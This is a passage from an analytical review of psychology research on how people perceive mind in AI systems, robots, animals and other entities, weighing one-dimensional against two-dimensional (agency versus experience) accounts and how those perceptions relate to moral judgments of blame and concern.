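Ladak and colleagues tested differences between pairs of entities instead of correlating the two scales, but their results allow a rough estimate of the correlation among the AIs. The next table groups the 14 systems by the differences they reported, with group 1 the highest.

| System | Type | Agency group | Experience group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Humanoid robot | 1 | 2 |
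| Cicero, AlphaZero | Game-playing programs | 1 | 3 |
| Full Self-Driving car | Tesla with automated driving | 1 | 4 |
| Spot, AgentGPT | Four-legged industrial robot, task-performing program | 2 | 4 |
| Replika | Companion chatbot | 3 | 2 |
| Wysa | Mental health chatbot | 3 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | General chatbot | 3 | 4 |
| Alexa, Siri, DALL-E | Voice assistants, image generator | 4 | 4 |
| Roomba | Robotic vacuum cleaner | 4 | 5 |
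| Jennie | Robotic puppy | 5 | 1 |

If systems in the same group share a rank, the two sets of ranks correlate at about 0.2. Without Jennie, the correlation rises to about 0.5. Both figures are approximate, because shared ranks leave out small differences between systems in the same group.

The reversal between Jennie and Cicero is therefore not typical of machines. Sophia scored high on both scales, Roomba scored low on both, and the other systems loosely follow the same pattern. Agency and experience correlated at −0.85 among the machines in the invented example of nine entities, which is more extreme than anything here. Still, a correlation of 0.5 is far below what one shared ranking would produce.

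Jennie is only one case, but its position is unlikely to be due to chance, because its lead on experience was at least medium-sized over 11 of the other 13 systems. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the robot's lifelike appearance and social purpose explain its score. People may also be applying their beliefs about real puppies, which feel a lot but plan very little.

### A factor analysis of mind and morality together

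The same survey included two questions about each entity's moral agency, such as how much it deserves to be held responsible for a bad outcome, and two about its moral patiency, such as how wrong it would be to harm it. Ladak and colleagues ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers assign questions to factors beforehand and then test how well that model reproduces the data. They found strong support for a model with four factors, each measured by two questions, and weak support for models with one or two factors.

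The one-factor model's poor fit may not be evidence against a single dimension of mind, because the model also had to account for moral judgments. Participants rated the river very low in agency and experience but still considered it quite wrong to harm. Answers like these would make a single factor fit badly even if everyone judged mind on exactly one dimension. A fair test would compare one factor with two using only the four questions about mind.

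Even that test would have a weakness, because the pain and pleasure questions differ by a single word. Answers to near-duplicate questions will agree unusually well whatever people think about minds. For two questions, Cronbach's alpha is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them. The published alpha of 0.97 for experience therefore implies that pain and pleasure correlate at about 0.94, while the alpha of 0.83 for agency implies that planning and self-control correlate at about 0.71. With only two questions per factor, no analysis can separate the effect of similar wording from a real dimension of experience.

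*Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* reports a factor analysis of eight measures of moral consideration for AIs, in which mind perception emerged as one of three dimensions. Because the analysis separated mind perception from other kinds of moral consideration, it provides little evidence about whether people attribute mind along one dimension or several.

### Robots and computers in earlier studies

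Reversals between machines and living things also appeared before chatbots became common. Ladak and colleagues describe a study published in 2022 that compared eight real machines, including Alexa, Siri and Sophia, with people, animals and other entities. Participants rated Roomba lowest in experience and Beam, a video telepresence robot, lowest in agency. They attributed more agency but less experience to each machine than to a human fetus.

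In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai, Miyake and colleagues had 48 Japanese adults in their twenties play a money game against a woman, a small robot and a computer. After each game, the players rated their opponent on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey. A factor analysis again produced two factors, experience and agency, but this time morality loaded on experience. The woman scored higher than both machines on experience, and the robot scored higher than the woman on agency.

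Before rotation, the first factor explained about four and a half times as much variance as the second, close to the ratio in the Japanese survey of seven targets. The eigenvalues were 9.59 and 2.12, or 53% and 12% of the variance in 18 capacities. The paper reports 43% and 19%, which probably describe the rotated factors and make the second factor look larger than it was before rotation.

The robot's lead on agency deserves some caution because Kawai and colleagues had told the players that it used artificial intelligence and could make decisions based on their facial expressions, while they introduced the woman simply as another participant. The study also had only three opponents, two of them machines, so the difference between the one woman and the machines had a large influence on the factors.

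### Chatbots and AI companions

A chatbot's rank on agency depends heavily on the questions people are asked. Ladak and colleagues measured agency by planning and self-control, and found that people attribute less of it to ChatGPT than to an ant. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but below adults, on a factor called Thinking. On Experience, they rated it below everything except robots. A single dimension can't produce this reversal in ChatGPT's rank relative to infants and animals.

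People may well think that ChatGPT knows more than an ant but is less able to pursue goals of its own. The three groups of capacities that Chen and colleagues found in ratings of language models from November 2024 support this explanation. The cognitive group includes reasoning, knowing, remembering and doing computations. The emotional group includes having intentions, beliefs, free will and thoughts, although the 2007 survey had classed thought as agency. People therefore seem to distinguish intelligence from an inner life in language models more than they distinguish acting from feeling. They may see planning and self-control as involving both intelligence and an inner life, which could be why ChatGPT scored only moderately on them.

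In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people rated a language model on 20 mental states. Two principal components explained 45.30% and 18.79% of the variance. One covered experience, including happiness, hope and relief, and the other covered intelligence, including memory, communication and knowing. These ratings can be used to estimate how closely judgments of experience and intelligence agree across raters.

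The researchers report a test of the difference between each person's two average scores, and the correlation follows from it:

- The intelligence scores have a standard deviation of 24.99 and the experience scores one of 19.06, so their variances add up to about 988.
- The average difference was 47.14 points, with a t value of 39.28. Multiplying 47.14 by the square root of 410 and dividing by 39.28 gives the standard deviation of the differences, about 24.3. Its square is about 590.
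- The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is therefore about 199, and the correlation is 199/(24.99 × 19.06), or about 0.42.

People who thought the model was more intelligent also tended to think it had more feelings. This link is stronger than the one between heart and mind scores for a robot (0.08 and 0.23) and about as strong as the weaker of the two for a beetle (0.43 and 0.58). This somewhat weakens the argument that people connect thought with emotion only in animals. However, a chatbot can display knowledge and talk about feelings in the same conversation, so the two ratings might be linked even if people judge intelligence and feelings separately.

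The part that the two scores don't share also predicts behaviour. After the ratings, participants made decisions and could revise them on a language model's advice. According to *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants who attributed more intelligence to the model took more of its advice, while attributing experience to it was negatively related to taking advice. Averaging the ratings of all 20 mental states into one score would combine these opposite relationships and could make beliefs about the model's mind look almost irrelevant to trust.

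Ratings of companion chatbots show a similar division. Banks and Li had people in public places chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a Replika companion the researchers had set up. They then rated Jackie on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. People who had already attributed more agency to AI expected more inspiration and personal growth from such a companion. Those who had already attributed more experience to AI expected to feel more in tune with it.

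In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis with eleven experiments run between 2020 and 2024, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted attributing more experience to language models but not more agency. The strength of the link depended on people's prior exposure to such models. If people had a single overall opinion of how much mind a language model has, loneliness should have predicted both ratings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that describing an AI as sentient raised general mind perception more than describing it as autonomous did.

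### When most ratings are near zero

A floor effect can make judgments on one dimension look as though they have two. If nearly everyone gives a machine the lowest possible rating for pain, the ratings hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with much else. Low ratings of experience are therefore sometimes mistaken for evidence of a second dimension.

Chen and colleagues report an extremely low average rating of 1.12 for the physiological capacities of language models, on a scale that starts at 1. Any rating above the minimum is at least 2, so at most about 12% of the ratings can have been above it. Emotional capacities averaged 1.75, which is also low but allows for more disagreement.

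To see how much a floor can matter, suppose that one overall judgment of mind completely determines both ratings. Agency ratings follow a normal distribution, and only the people who see the most mind in the machine give it any experience at all, all at the same level. If a share p of raters does so, the correlation between agency and experience is

φ(z)/√(p(1 − p)),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point.

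| Raters who attribute any experience | Correlation with agency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.73 |
| 12% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.27 |

Although these raters use only one dimension, the correlation can fall as low as 0.27. Two capacities with the same floor, such as hunger and tiredness, would still correlate perfectly with each other. A factor analysis could then give them their own factor simply because almost everyone denies both. This may explain some of the separation between cognitive, emotional and physiological capacities in ratings of language models.

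The floor probably also lowered the correlation of 0.42 in the trust study. Experience scores averaged 12.25, with a standard deviation of 19.06. Because the scores can't go below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that many scores were near zero and a minority were much higher. The real connection between perceived intelligence and perceived feeling may therefore be somewhat stronger.

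In averages across entities, low ratings of machines' experience tend to enlarge the general factor because they place machines with rocks near the bottom of the scale. These ratings show only that people think current machines feel very little. People might judge later machines differently, since participants in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones.

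Direct comparisons could avoid the floor effect. Someone who gives both Roomba and Jennie a zero for pain may still think one comes closer to feeling it. Jacobs found that people preferred human-made art to AI-generated art more strongly when they had to choose between them than when they used a numerical scale. That experiment was about art, not minds, but the paired comparisons in the 2007 survey would have had the same advantage for rating its robot.

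### Whether machines fit on one ladder

If mental capacities form a ladder, with planning on a lower rung than feeling pain, people could give machines moderate agency and almost no experience while still judging on one dimension. The Rasch model, which researchers also use for school tests, expresses this idea as an equation. If P is the proportion of people who say that an entity has a capacity, then

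ln(P/(1 − P)) = m − d,

where m is how much mind the entity has and d is how difficult the capacity is to attain. The left side is called the log-odds. Subtracting the equation for experience from the equation for agency removes m, so the difference in log-odds should be the same for every entity.

The scores published by Ladak and colleagues allow a rough check that treats each average as the percentage of people who said yes, though participants used a sliding scale.

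| Entity | Agency | Experience | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 39.42 | between 4.86 and 16.87 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Jennie | 21.85 | 16.87 | 0.3 |
| Adult human | 93.72 | 96.93 | −0.7 |

The differences should be equal, but they are far apart. The figure for the adult is the least reliable, because near the top of the scale a few points change the log-odds a great deal. But comparing Cicero with the toddler leads to the same conclusion without logarithms. If people attributed mind along a single dimension, entities with equal ratings for agency would also have equal ratings for experience, and Cicero and the toddler clearly differ in experience despite their equal agency.

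Someone who thinks people attribute mind along a single dimension could argue that they do so only for living things and judge machines separately. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a new kind of entity, neither fully animate nor fully inanimate. People also rated the corporation, which isn't alive either, higher on agency than on experience, as they did the AIs. On this view, the second dimension would mostly reflect whether something is alive.

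The survey's animal ratings make even this version doubtful. Of the five species, respondents rated the chicken lowest in agency but the ant lowest in experience.

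## Experiments that change one attribution and measure the other

A chicken and an ant differ in many ways, so we can't tell from people's ratings which differences affected their judgments of each animal's planning or feelings. An experimenter can instead keep the entity the same, change only what participants learn about its feelings, and check whether their ratings of its planning also change. Because participants receive a description at random, the groups should have similar rating habits, tastes and general knowledge.

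If people make a single judgment of how much mind an entity has, evidence that it feels should lead them to attribute more planning to it, and evidence that it plans should lead them to attribute more feeling. Spillover is an effect on capacities that the description of the entity left out. If people make two judgments, one can change without the other, which is called a dissociation.

If people make a single judgment of mind, we can also predict the size of the spillover. Suppose each extra unit of mind they attribute raises agency ratings by *a* points and experience ratings by *b* points. Evidence of feeling should then raise agency ratings *a/b* times as much as experience ratings, and evidence of planning should raise experience ratings *b/a* times as much as agency ratings. These ratios multiply to 1 whatever *a* and *b* are.

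If people judge agency and experience separately and the two judgments are unrelated, both ratios are zero. But people might make two judgments and still use each to predict the other, because the two correlate at r across the entities they know. The best straight-line prediction has a slope of r × s(A)/s(E) for agency from experience and r × s(E)/s(A) for experience from agency, where s(A) and s(E) are the standard deviations of agency and experience. The product of the two ratios is then r², because the standard deviations cancel. Two correlated dimensions should therefore produce partial spillover.

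### Corion, autonomous or sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It reports three pilot studies with 374 people and four preregistered experiments with 2,702, all US adults recruited online. In the pilots, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words, 100 ranked the capacities that belong to each, and 150 tested draft descriptions. Participants linked autonomy with free will, self-control and making one's own choices. They linked sentience mainly with emotions, pain and pleasure, but also with free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence.

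The experiments were about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In Experiment 1, 254 people read either that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time, or that it can do neither. In Experiment 2, 256 people read either that Corion has senses, moods and emotions, or that it has none. Everyone then read about a workday when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion from 0 to 100 on six capacities for autonomy, such as deciding its own goals, and six for sentience, such as feeling pain.

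Participants in Experiments 3 (741 people) and 4 (1,451 people) read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels themselves influenced people.

The next table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For Experiments 3 and 4, the values come from the published F statistics through the formula d = 2√(F/df), where df is the residual degrees of freedom.

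| Experiment | Capacity described | Effect on perceived autonomy | Effect on perceived sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | 3.20 | 1.30 |
| 2 | Sentience | 1.64 | 2.91 |
| 3 | Autonomy | 3.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Sentience | 0.45 | 3.36 |
| 4 | Autonomy | 2.55 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Sentience | 0.43 | 2.55 |

Spillover was large in the first two experiments. Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived autonomy by 63 points and perceived sentience by about 30, a ratio of 0.47. Describing it as sentient raised perceived sentience by 63 points and perceived autonomy by about 37, a ratio of 0.59. The ratios multiply to 0.28, which corresponds to two dimensions that correlate at about 0.53, well below the estimated 0.83 between pain and planning in the 2007 survey.

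This calculation probably understates the evidence for a single dimension, though. Someone who has just read that Corion has no moods can rate its emotion low without making any judgment about its mind. Answers like this inflate the effects on the described capacities and so shrink both ratios. If repeating the description accounted for a little under half of each 63-point effect, the ratios for the remainder would multiply to 1.

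Experiments 3 and 4 are more informative because participants learned about both sentience and autonomy. Spillover fell to between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier size. The sentience description explained 4–5% of the differences in perceived autonomy that remained after accounting for the autonomy description, and the autonomy description explained about 2% of the corresponding differences in perceived sentience. Each description explained 62–74% of the corresponding differences in perceptions of the capacity it described. Most of the spillover in the first two experiments therefore seems to come from participants filling gaps in the description. If every sign of feeling automatically raised one overall judgment of mind, it should have raised perceived autonomy about as much in the later experiments as in the first two.

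The participants also had no trouble rating Corion high on one kind of capacity and low on the other. This shows that people can judge the two separately when someone describes them separately, but it may not show that they usually do. Pauketat and colleagues found three dimensions in exploratory factor analyses, with sentience distinct from autonomy, but this is also weak evidence that people usually separate the two. In the combined experiments, random assignment made the two descriptions unrelated, so the ratings were almost certain to separate.

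One result in Experiment 2 fits a single dimension better. Perceived autonomy and perceived sentience correlated at 0.78 across all participants. Part of this correlation comes from the two groups having read different descriptions. Removing that part, using the published effect sizes, leaves a correlation of about 0.6 among people who read the same description. Within each group, participants who thought Corion felt more also tended to think it was more autonomous. One overall judgment of mind could explain this, but some participants may instead have rated everything low because they didn't believe any AI could be as the researchers described.

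Sentience had a larger effect than autonomy on general mind perception (2.14 standard deviations against 1.47), but this may only be because ratings of emotional capacities had more room to rise. The measure averaged emotional capacities, such as having feelings, with cognitive ones, such as thinking analytically. The description of sentience nearly told participants how to answer the questions about emotion, while an assistant that does calculations presumably scored fairly high on analytical thinking in every version. The larger effect therefore may not mean that feeling is closer to the core of what people mean by a mind.

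### Whether anything that feels can also act

Sentience raised perceived autonomy more than autonomy raised perceived sentience. In the first two experiments, the difference was about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 15, so that result alone could be due to chance. But the difference was in the same direction in Experiments 3 and 4, and the three comparisons together leave little doubt that it is real.

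Pauketat and colleagues suggest that thinking of something as sentient leads people to think of it as autonomous too. A single judgment of mind could produce the same asymmetry if people treat feeling as stronger evidence of a mind than independent action. But people could also infer one trait from the other without any concept of "how much mind" something has, and this explains the asymmetry at least as well. Nearly everything that people believe can feel, such as a dog or a child, can also act on its own, but a robotic vacuum cleaner acts on its own and most people think it feels nothing. Suppose someone knows of ten things that feel, all of which act, and five more that act without feeling. Learning that something feels would make that person certain that it acts, while learning that it acts would make feeling only two-thirds likely.

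The meaning of the word "sentience" may also contribute to the asymmetry, since people in the pilots thought it included free will. It can't be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry was about as large in Experiment 4, which didn't use the word.

Participants could also infer more from the descriptions than the researchers intended. In the description of autonomy, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, then decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. A machine that does this has presumably sensed the breeze and perhaps become curious about it. Perceiving with the senses was one of the sentient capacities participants rated, so some of the apparent spillover from autonomy to sentience may be a direct effect of the description. A description of autonomy without these implications might have made the asymmetry larger.

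Another problem is that the comparison groups read explicit denials instead of a neutral description, so the effects combine what people infer from the presence of a capacity with what they infer from its absence. People told that Corion can't feel anything may have seen it as more like a simple tool, and so as less autonomous, even if telling people that it can feel did not make it seem more autonomous.

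Weisman, Markman and Dweck (2015), in *Reasoning about sentience and animacy*, tested such inferences while giving participants much less information. Participants read a story in which a character looked into a closed box, reported one fact about whatever was inside, and asked whether something else was true of it. For example, the character might report that it can hear someone talking and ask whether it can be in a bad mood sometimes. The facts and questions concerned emotion, perception, spontaneous movement or noise, and materials such as plastic. Answers ran from −1.5 ("Really no") to 1.5 ("Really yes").

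| Participants | Same kind of capacity | Different kind of capacity | Capacity and inanimate material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 US adults | 0.57 | 0.23 | −1.03 |
| 64 US children aged four and five | 0.59 | 0.49 | −0.33 |
| 80 adults in India | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.53 |

The US adults made only weak inferences from one kind of capacity to another. If one fact had been enough to change their overall judgment of mind, they should have answered both kinds of question more confidently, and with about equal confidence. The children's answers came closer to this pattern, as did a few of the results from children in Weisman's dissertation. Adults in India also showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of question, but their inferences were weak throughout.

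The US adults were far more confident that something made of plastic, metal, glass or clay had none of these capacities. People may decide whether something could have a mind at all before they judge how much mind it has. That first judgment would create a large general factor in a list that includes rocks and chairs, without linking the capacities of living things very closely.

These results do not clearly show the asymmetry found with Corion. US adults gave somewhat more positive answers after facts about emotion, but also to questions about emotion. Both differences could have arisen because people inferred one emotion from another. "Autonomy" here meant only moving or making noise spontaneously, which is much less than planning.

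### Robots with a social or an economic job

In other experiments, only one attribution changed. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, did not directly tell participants what a robot could think or feel. In Study 1A, 151 people in London libraries and cafés read about four robots that, depending on the group, could work in social jobs (such as keeping lonely people company), could work in economic jobs (such as selling things in a shop), or had no stated job. In Study 2, 172 people saw pictures of robots with a description of high or low social or economic value, or with no description. Participants rated the robots' emotion (experiencing emotions, having feelings, being emotional) and cognition (exercising self-control, thinking analytically, being rational) from 0 to 100.

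| Study | Description | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Social job | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| 1A | Economic job | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| 1A | No stated job | 11.6 | 64.6 |
| 2, social group | High social value | 36.9 | 60.0 |
| 2, social group | No description | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| 2, economic group | Low economic value | 23.0 | 51.3 |
| 2, economic group | No description | 21.9 | 60.1 |

A social role raised attributions of emotion by about 12 points without reliably changing attributions of cognition. Low economic value lowered attributions of cognition by about 9 points without reliably changing attributions of emotion. This double dissociation is harder to reconcile with a single judgment than either result alone, because if only emotion had changed, we might suspect that the cognition questions were too crude to detect a change.

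Study 1A is too small to rule out spillover by itself. With about 50 people in each group, the difference in attributed cognition between social and economic robots is uncertain by roughly 9 points either way. If spillover were proportionally as large as it was from Corion's sentience, it would be about 7 points, which the study could easily have missed. The replications make an effect that large less likely. The corresponding difference was under one point in Study 1B, in which 50 people rated all three kinds of robot, and in Study 2, which compared robots of high and low social value.

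The choice of questions may also have hidden some spillover. Many people think being emotional is the opposite of being rational. A social role could have led people to attribute more mind to the robot overall while making it seem less rational, leaving the cognition score unchanged. Questions about remembering or planning would avoid this problem.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues' video presenting language models as companions raised both cognitive and emotional ratings, and did so again nine months later in a second study of 604 people. However, they based the video on philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs and goals, and the narrator described language models as having agency and intentions as well as offering company. Both ratings could have risen because the video gave people reasons for both kinds of attribution. In Wang and Krumhuber's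 study, by comparison, the caregiver and sales robots differed mainly in their jobs.

*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* provides a more direct comparison with Corion. Participants read about George, a complex social robot that could make several thousand movements and either could or could not detect and show emotions. In a pretest with 75 people, emotional ability raised George's perceived experience (capacity to feel) from 1.48 to 3.25 on a seven-point scale. Its perceived agency (capacity to think and act) rose only from 3.9 to 4.24, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main experiments, with 429 and 677 people, emotional ability raised perceived experience by about 1.7 and 1.8 points but agency by only about 0.1 and 0.4.

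The spillover from feeling to agency was roughly a tenth to a quarter of the effect on experience, compared with three fifths for Corion in Experiment 2. Both versions of George could move in thousands of ways, so participants had less need to infer its ability to act from its emotions. This supports the view that spillover occurs mostly when people lack information about the other capacity.

Evidence of agency can lower attributed experience. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which greater autonomy made technology seem more competent and agentic but less capable of pain and pleasure. If people judged mind along a single dimension, these attributions would have risen or fallen together. Corion's autonomy may have had the opposite effect on attributed experience because it included inner goals and motivations, which a machine doesn't need in order to work unsupervised.

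### Seeing an entity harmed

People sometimes attribute more mind to an entity after learning that someone has hurt it on purpose. Ward and colleagues reported this "harm-made mind" effect in 2013 for a robot, a patient in a vegetative state and a dead person. One explanation is that people expect a wrongdoer to have a victim, and a victim has to be able to suffer. The effect could also look like support for a single dimension, because evidence of suffering seemed to make people attribute more mind in general.

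But Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, note that Ward and colleagues combined agency and experience in one index. A rise in that index could come entirely from experience. Participants also showed the reverse effect for a fully conscious human victim, attributing less mind to the victim after the harm.

In Küster and Swiderska's experiment, 253 people each saw one picture of a human or robotic avatar, with or without a burn on its face, while a hand pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower. The burn led people to attribute more experience to the avatar, though it explained only about 3% of the variance. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no reliable difference. Küster and Swiderska didn't measure agency because they considered it a property of the person doing the harm, so their results can't show whether the burn raised it too.

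The experiments with George, a robot, measured agency and experience separately. Dr. Richardson either oiled George's circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. The stabbing raised George's perceived capacity for pain by about 0.3 points in one experiment and 0.4 in the other. The average rating of its other capacities changed by −0.05 and −0.01 points. The 95% confidence intervals for that change reached only 0.15 in both experiments, so the other capacities can't have risen as much as pain did, on average. Even within experience, harm seems to have affected pain without affecting the capacities that usually accompany it.

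The researchers nevertheless report that harm indirectly increased attributions of mind by increasing perceived pain. Their mediation analysis divides the effect of harm into a part that passes through perceived pain and a part that doesn't. For experience, the two parts had opposite signs and almost cancelled out, and the researchers suggest that people may deny a victim's mind to excuse the harm. For agency, only the indirect part was statistically reliable. But the link from pain to the other capacities is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned harm but not perceived pain. People who thought George could feel more pain also tended to attribute more of everything else to it, as they do in ordinary surveys.

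## Whether one score or two better predicts moral judgment

People may distinguish feeling from acting even if the distinction makes little practical difference. Researchers could safely average agency and experience into one score for how much mind an entity has if that score predicted people's behaviour towards the entity as accurately as the two separate scores. Moral judgments are a demanding test of whether averaging is safe, because on the two-dimensional view agency and experience have different moral consequences.

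### Moral agents and moral patients

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong, which makes an entity a suitable target for blame and punishment. An entity has moral patiency if others can treat it rightly or wrongly, which gives it a claim to protection. Most adults have a high degree of both. Gray and Wegner (2009) point out that a child often seems to have more moral patiency than an adult because children are more sensitive to harm.

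In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand immoral acts in terms of two minds, an agent who intends the act and a patient who suffers from it. If so, an entity's perceived agency should mainly affect how much people blame it, and its perceived experience should mainly affect how much they want to protect it. If people judged only how much mind an entity has, blame and the desire to protect it should rise together.

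People don't attribute mind to companies along a single dimension. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) reports four experiments in which participants thought that companies could have intentions but couldn't feel pain. Participants felt anger at companies that did wrong but no sympathy for companies that were wronged, and companies' low perceived capacity for experience statistically accounted for the lack of sympathy.

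### Six judgments from the 2007 survey

For four of the six personal judgments in the 2007 survey, respondents said which character they liked more, would save from destruction, would make happy, and thought more likely to have a soul. These four judgments correlated with both Experience and Agency, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.72. Gray and colleagues suggested that people had thought of mind as a single dimension because both Experience and Agency increase from no mind to an adult human mind, and respondents valued characters more along the same range.

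Each of the other two judgments correlated strongly with one dimension and weakly with the other. Respondents' views on which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. Their views on which character would be more painful to harm correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency.

The rotation exaggerates these differences because it forces Agency and Experience to be uncorrelated. We can estimate what the correlations would have been with plain averages of the capacities from the loadings in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007).

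| Judgment | Average of 7 agency capacities | Average of 11 experience capacities | Average of all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Painful to harm | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

With plain averages, the "wrong" dimension predicts each judgment fairly well, and a single score predicts it nearly as well as the "right" dimension does. A researcher who measured only one of these judgments might see no reason to use two scores.

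Still, the contrast factor adds a lot. The general factor explains about 54% of the variance in punishment and 62% in reluctance to harm. Adding the contrast raises these figures to 72% and 79%, although the contrast explains only 8% of the variance in the capacities themselves. The 8% describes how much the characters differ along the contrast, which doesn't limit how much those differences matter to a particular judgment. Similarly, whether a mushroom is poisonous can have little to do with how it looks but a great deal to do with whether people eat it.

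The contrast matters most for predicting whether respondents would rather punish a character or spare it. If we standardise the two judgments and subtract one from the other, the contrast explains at least 42% of the variance in the difference. The general factor explains less than 1%, because it predicts both judgments about equally well. The contrast can't have explained more than about 6% of the variance in any of the first four judgments, since their correlations with Agency and Experience differed by at most 0.34.

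### How much 13 characters can show

All these correlations are across only 13 characters. If we treat the characters as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.49 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82, and about −0.38 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.22. More respondents would not have narrowed these intervals much, because the uncertainty comes from the number of characters. The characters weren't in fact a random sample, and one unusual character, such as God, could have strongly influenced the results.

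Gray and colleagues reported that the two correlations differed significantly for both judgments, with z values of 2.86 for punishment and 2.10 for harm. A standard test for comparing correlations within one sample reproduces the value for harm but gives only about 1.97 for punishment, barely past the usual threshold of 1.96. The published 2.86 would be roughly right if punishment had correlated with Experience at −0.22 instead of 0.22, so the article may be missing a minus sign. This is only a guess, but if it is correct, the general factor's correlation with punishment falls from about 0.73 to 0.42.

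The survey is therefore suggestive evidence that two scores predict moral judgment better than one. It can't establish by how much.

### Moral judgments of AI systems

Ladak and colleagues provide a much larger test, with nearly 7,000 ratings of 14 AI systems. For moral agency, they averaged how much responsibility the entity deserves and how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. For moral patiency, they averaged how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves. They then used regression to estimate how much each moral score changes when perceived agency or experience rises by one point and the other stays the same. All scales run from 0 to 100.

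| Judgment | Entities | One more point of agency | One more point of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | AIs | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Moral agency | Other entities | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Moral patiency | AIs | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Moral patiency | Other entities | 0.13 | 0.43 |

For non-AI entities such as people, animals and objects, the results are close to the two-dimensional prediction. Perceived experience adds nothing to the prediction of moral agency, and it predicts moral patiency much more strongly than perceived agency does. The pattern is less clear for AIs, because perceived agency and experience predict their moral agency about equally well.

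A single score could still explain unequal effects if one capacity were a better indicator of mind than the other. But then it should be the better indicator for every judgment, so the ratio of the two effects should stay the same. For AIs, the ratio of agency to experience is about 1.1 for moral agency and 0.5 for moral patiency. With standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02, chance is a poor explanation for this difference. No weighted average of agency and experience can predict both judgments as well as two separate scores can. (A study of just one judgment could never show this, because some weighted average always fits one judgment as well as two scores do.)

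The near-equality of the two effects on the moral agency of AIs is less secure than the difference in ratios. When Ladak and colleagues analysed all 26 entities together, the estimated effects on the moral agency of AIs became 0.36 for perceived agency and 0.10 for perceived experience. The effects on moral patiency became 0.25 and 0.52, so their ratio barely changed. Perceived experience therefore seems to affect how responsible people hold an AI, but it could matter much less than perceived agency.

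These regressions also measure something different from the 2007 correlations. They include a separate adjustment for each entity, which accounts for most of the differences between, say, Roomba and ChatGPT. The estimates therefore mainly show that people who attribute more feeling than average to Roomba also tend to show more concern for it. They don't show whether the AIs that seem to feel most, on average, receive the most concern.

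Perceived agency and experience together explain only 11% of the variance in judgments of AIs' moral agency and 18% in judgments of their moral patiency.

### What averaging hides about Jennie and Cicero

Averaging agency and experience gives Jennie, the robotic puppy, a single score of 19.4. The score for Cicero, the Diplomacy program, must be higher, between 22.1 and 28.1, because its lead on agency is larger than Jennie's lead on experience. If people's concern followed the single score, they would have been more concerned about Cicero than about Jennie.

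Jennie had the highest moral patiency of all 14 AIs, at 35.92, and its lead over Cicero was at least medium-sized. Jennie's one clear advantage was in perceived experience, which the average does not show.

Using two scores improves the prediction but doesn't fully correct it. The regression for AIs, applied to these averages, predicts a moral patiency of about 29 for Jennie and between 27 and 32 for Cicero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a physical body may also increase concern, since the four AIs with the highest moral patiency were Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla. But a body alone can't be enough, because Roomba has one and ranked last.

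The moral agency ratings fit neither account well. Cicero had the highest perceived agency of any AI, but its moral agency was higher only than that of Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero. The self-driving Tesla had the highest moral agency of the AIs, with a score statistically indistinguishable from a chimpanzee's. People may have been thinking about how much damage each system could do, since a car is more likely to kill someone than a board-game program is. One of the two questions encouraged this by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person.

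The two-dimensional view also has mixed success with the corporation and the river. The corporation had very high moral agency and only moderate moral patiency, much as the view predicts for something that seems to plan but not to feel. But neither one score for mind nor two can explain people's concern for the river.

### Blame when an AI does wrong

Studies of specific wrongdoing also suggest that blame may not depend on agency alone. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents. In one, an AI photo service labelled a user's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated the AI's mind on a scale from 1 to 7 and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

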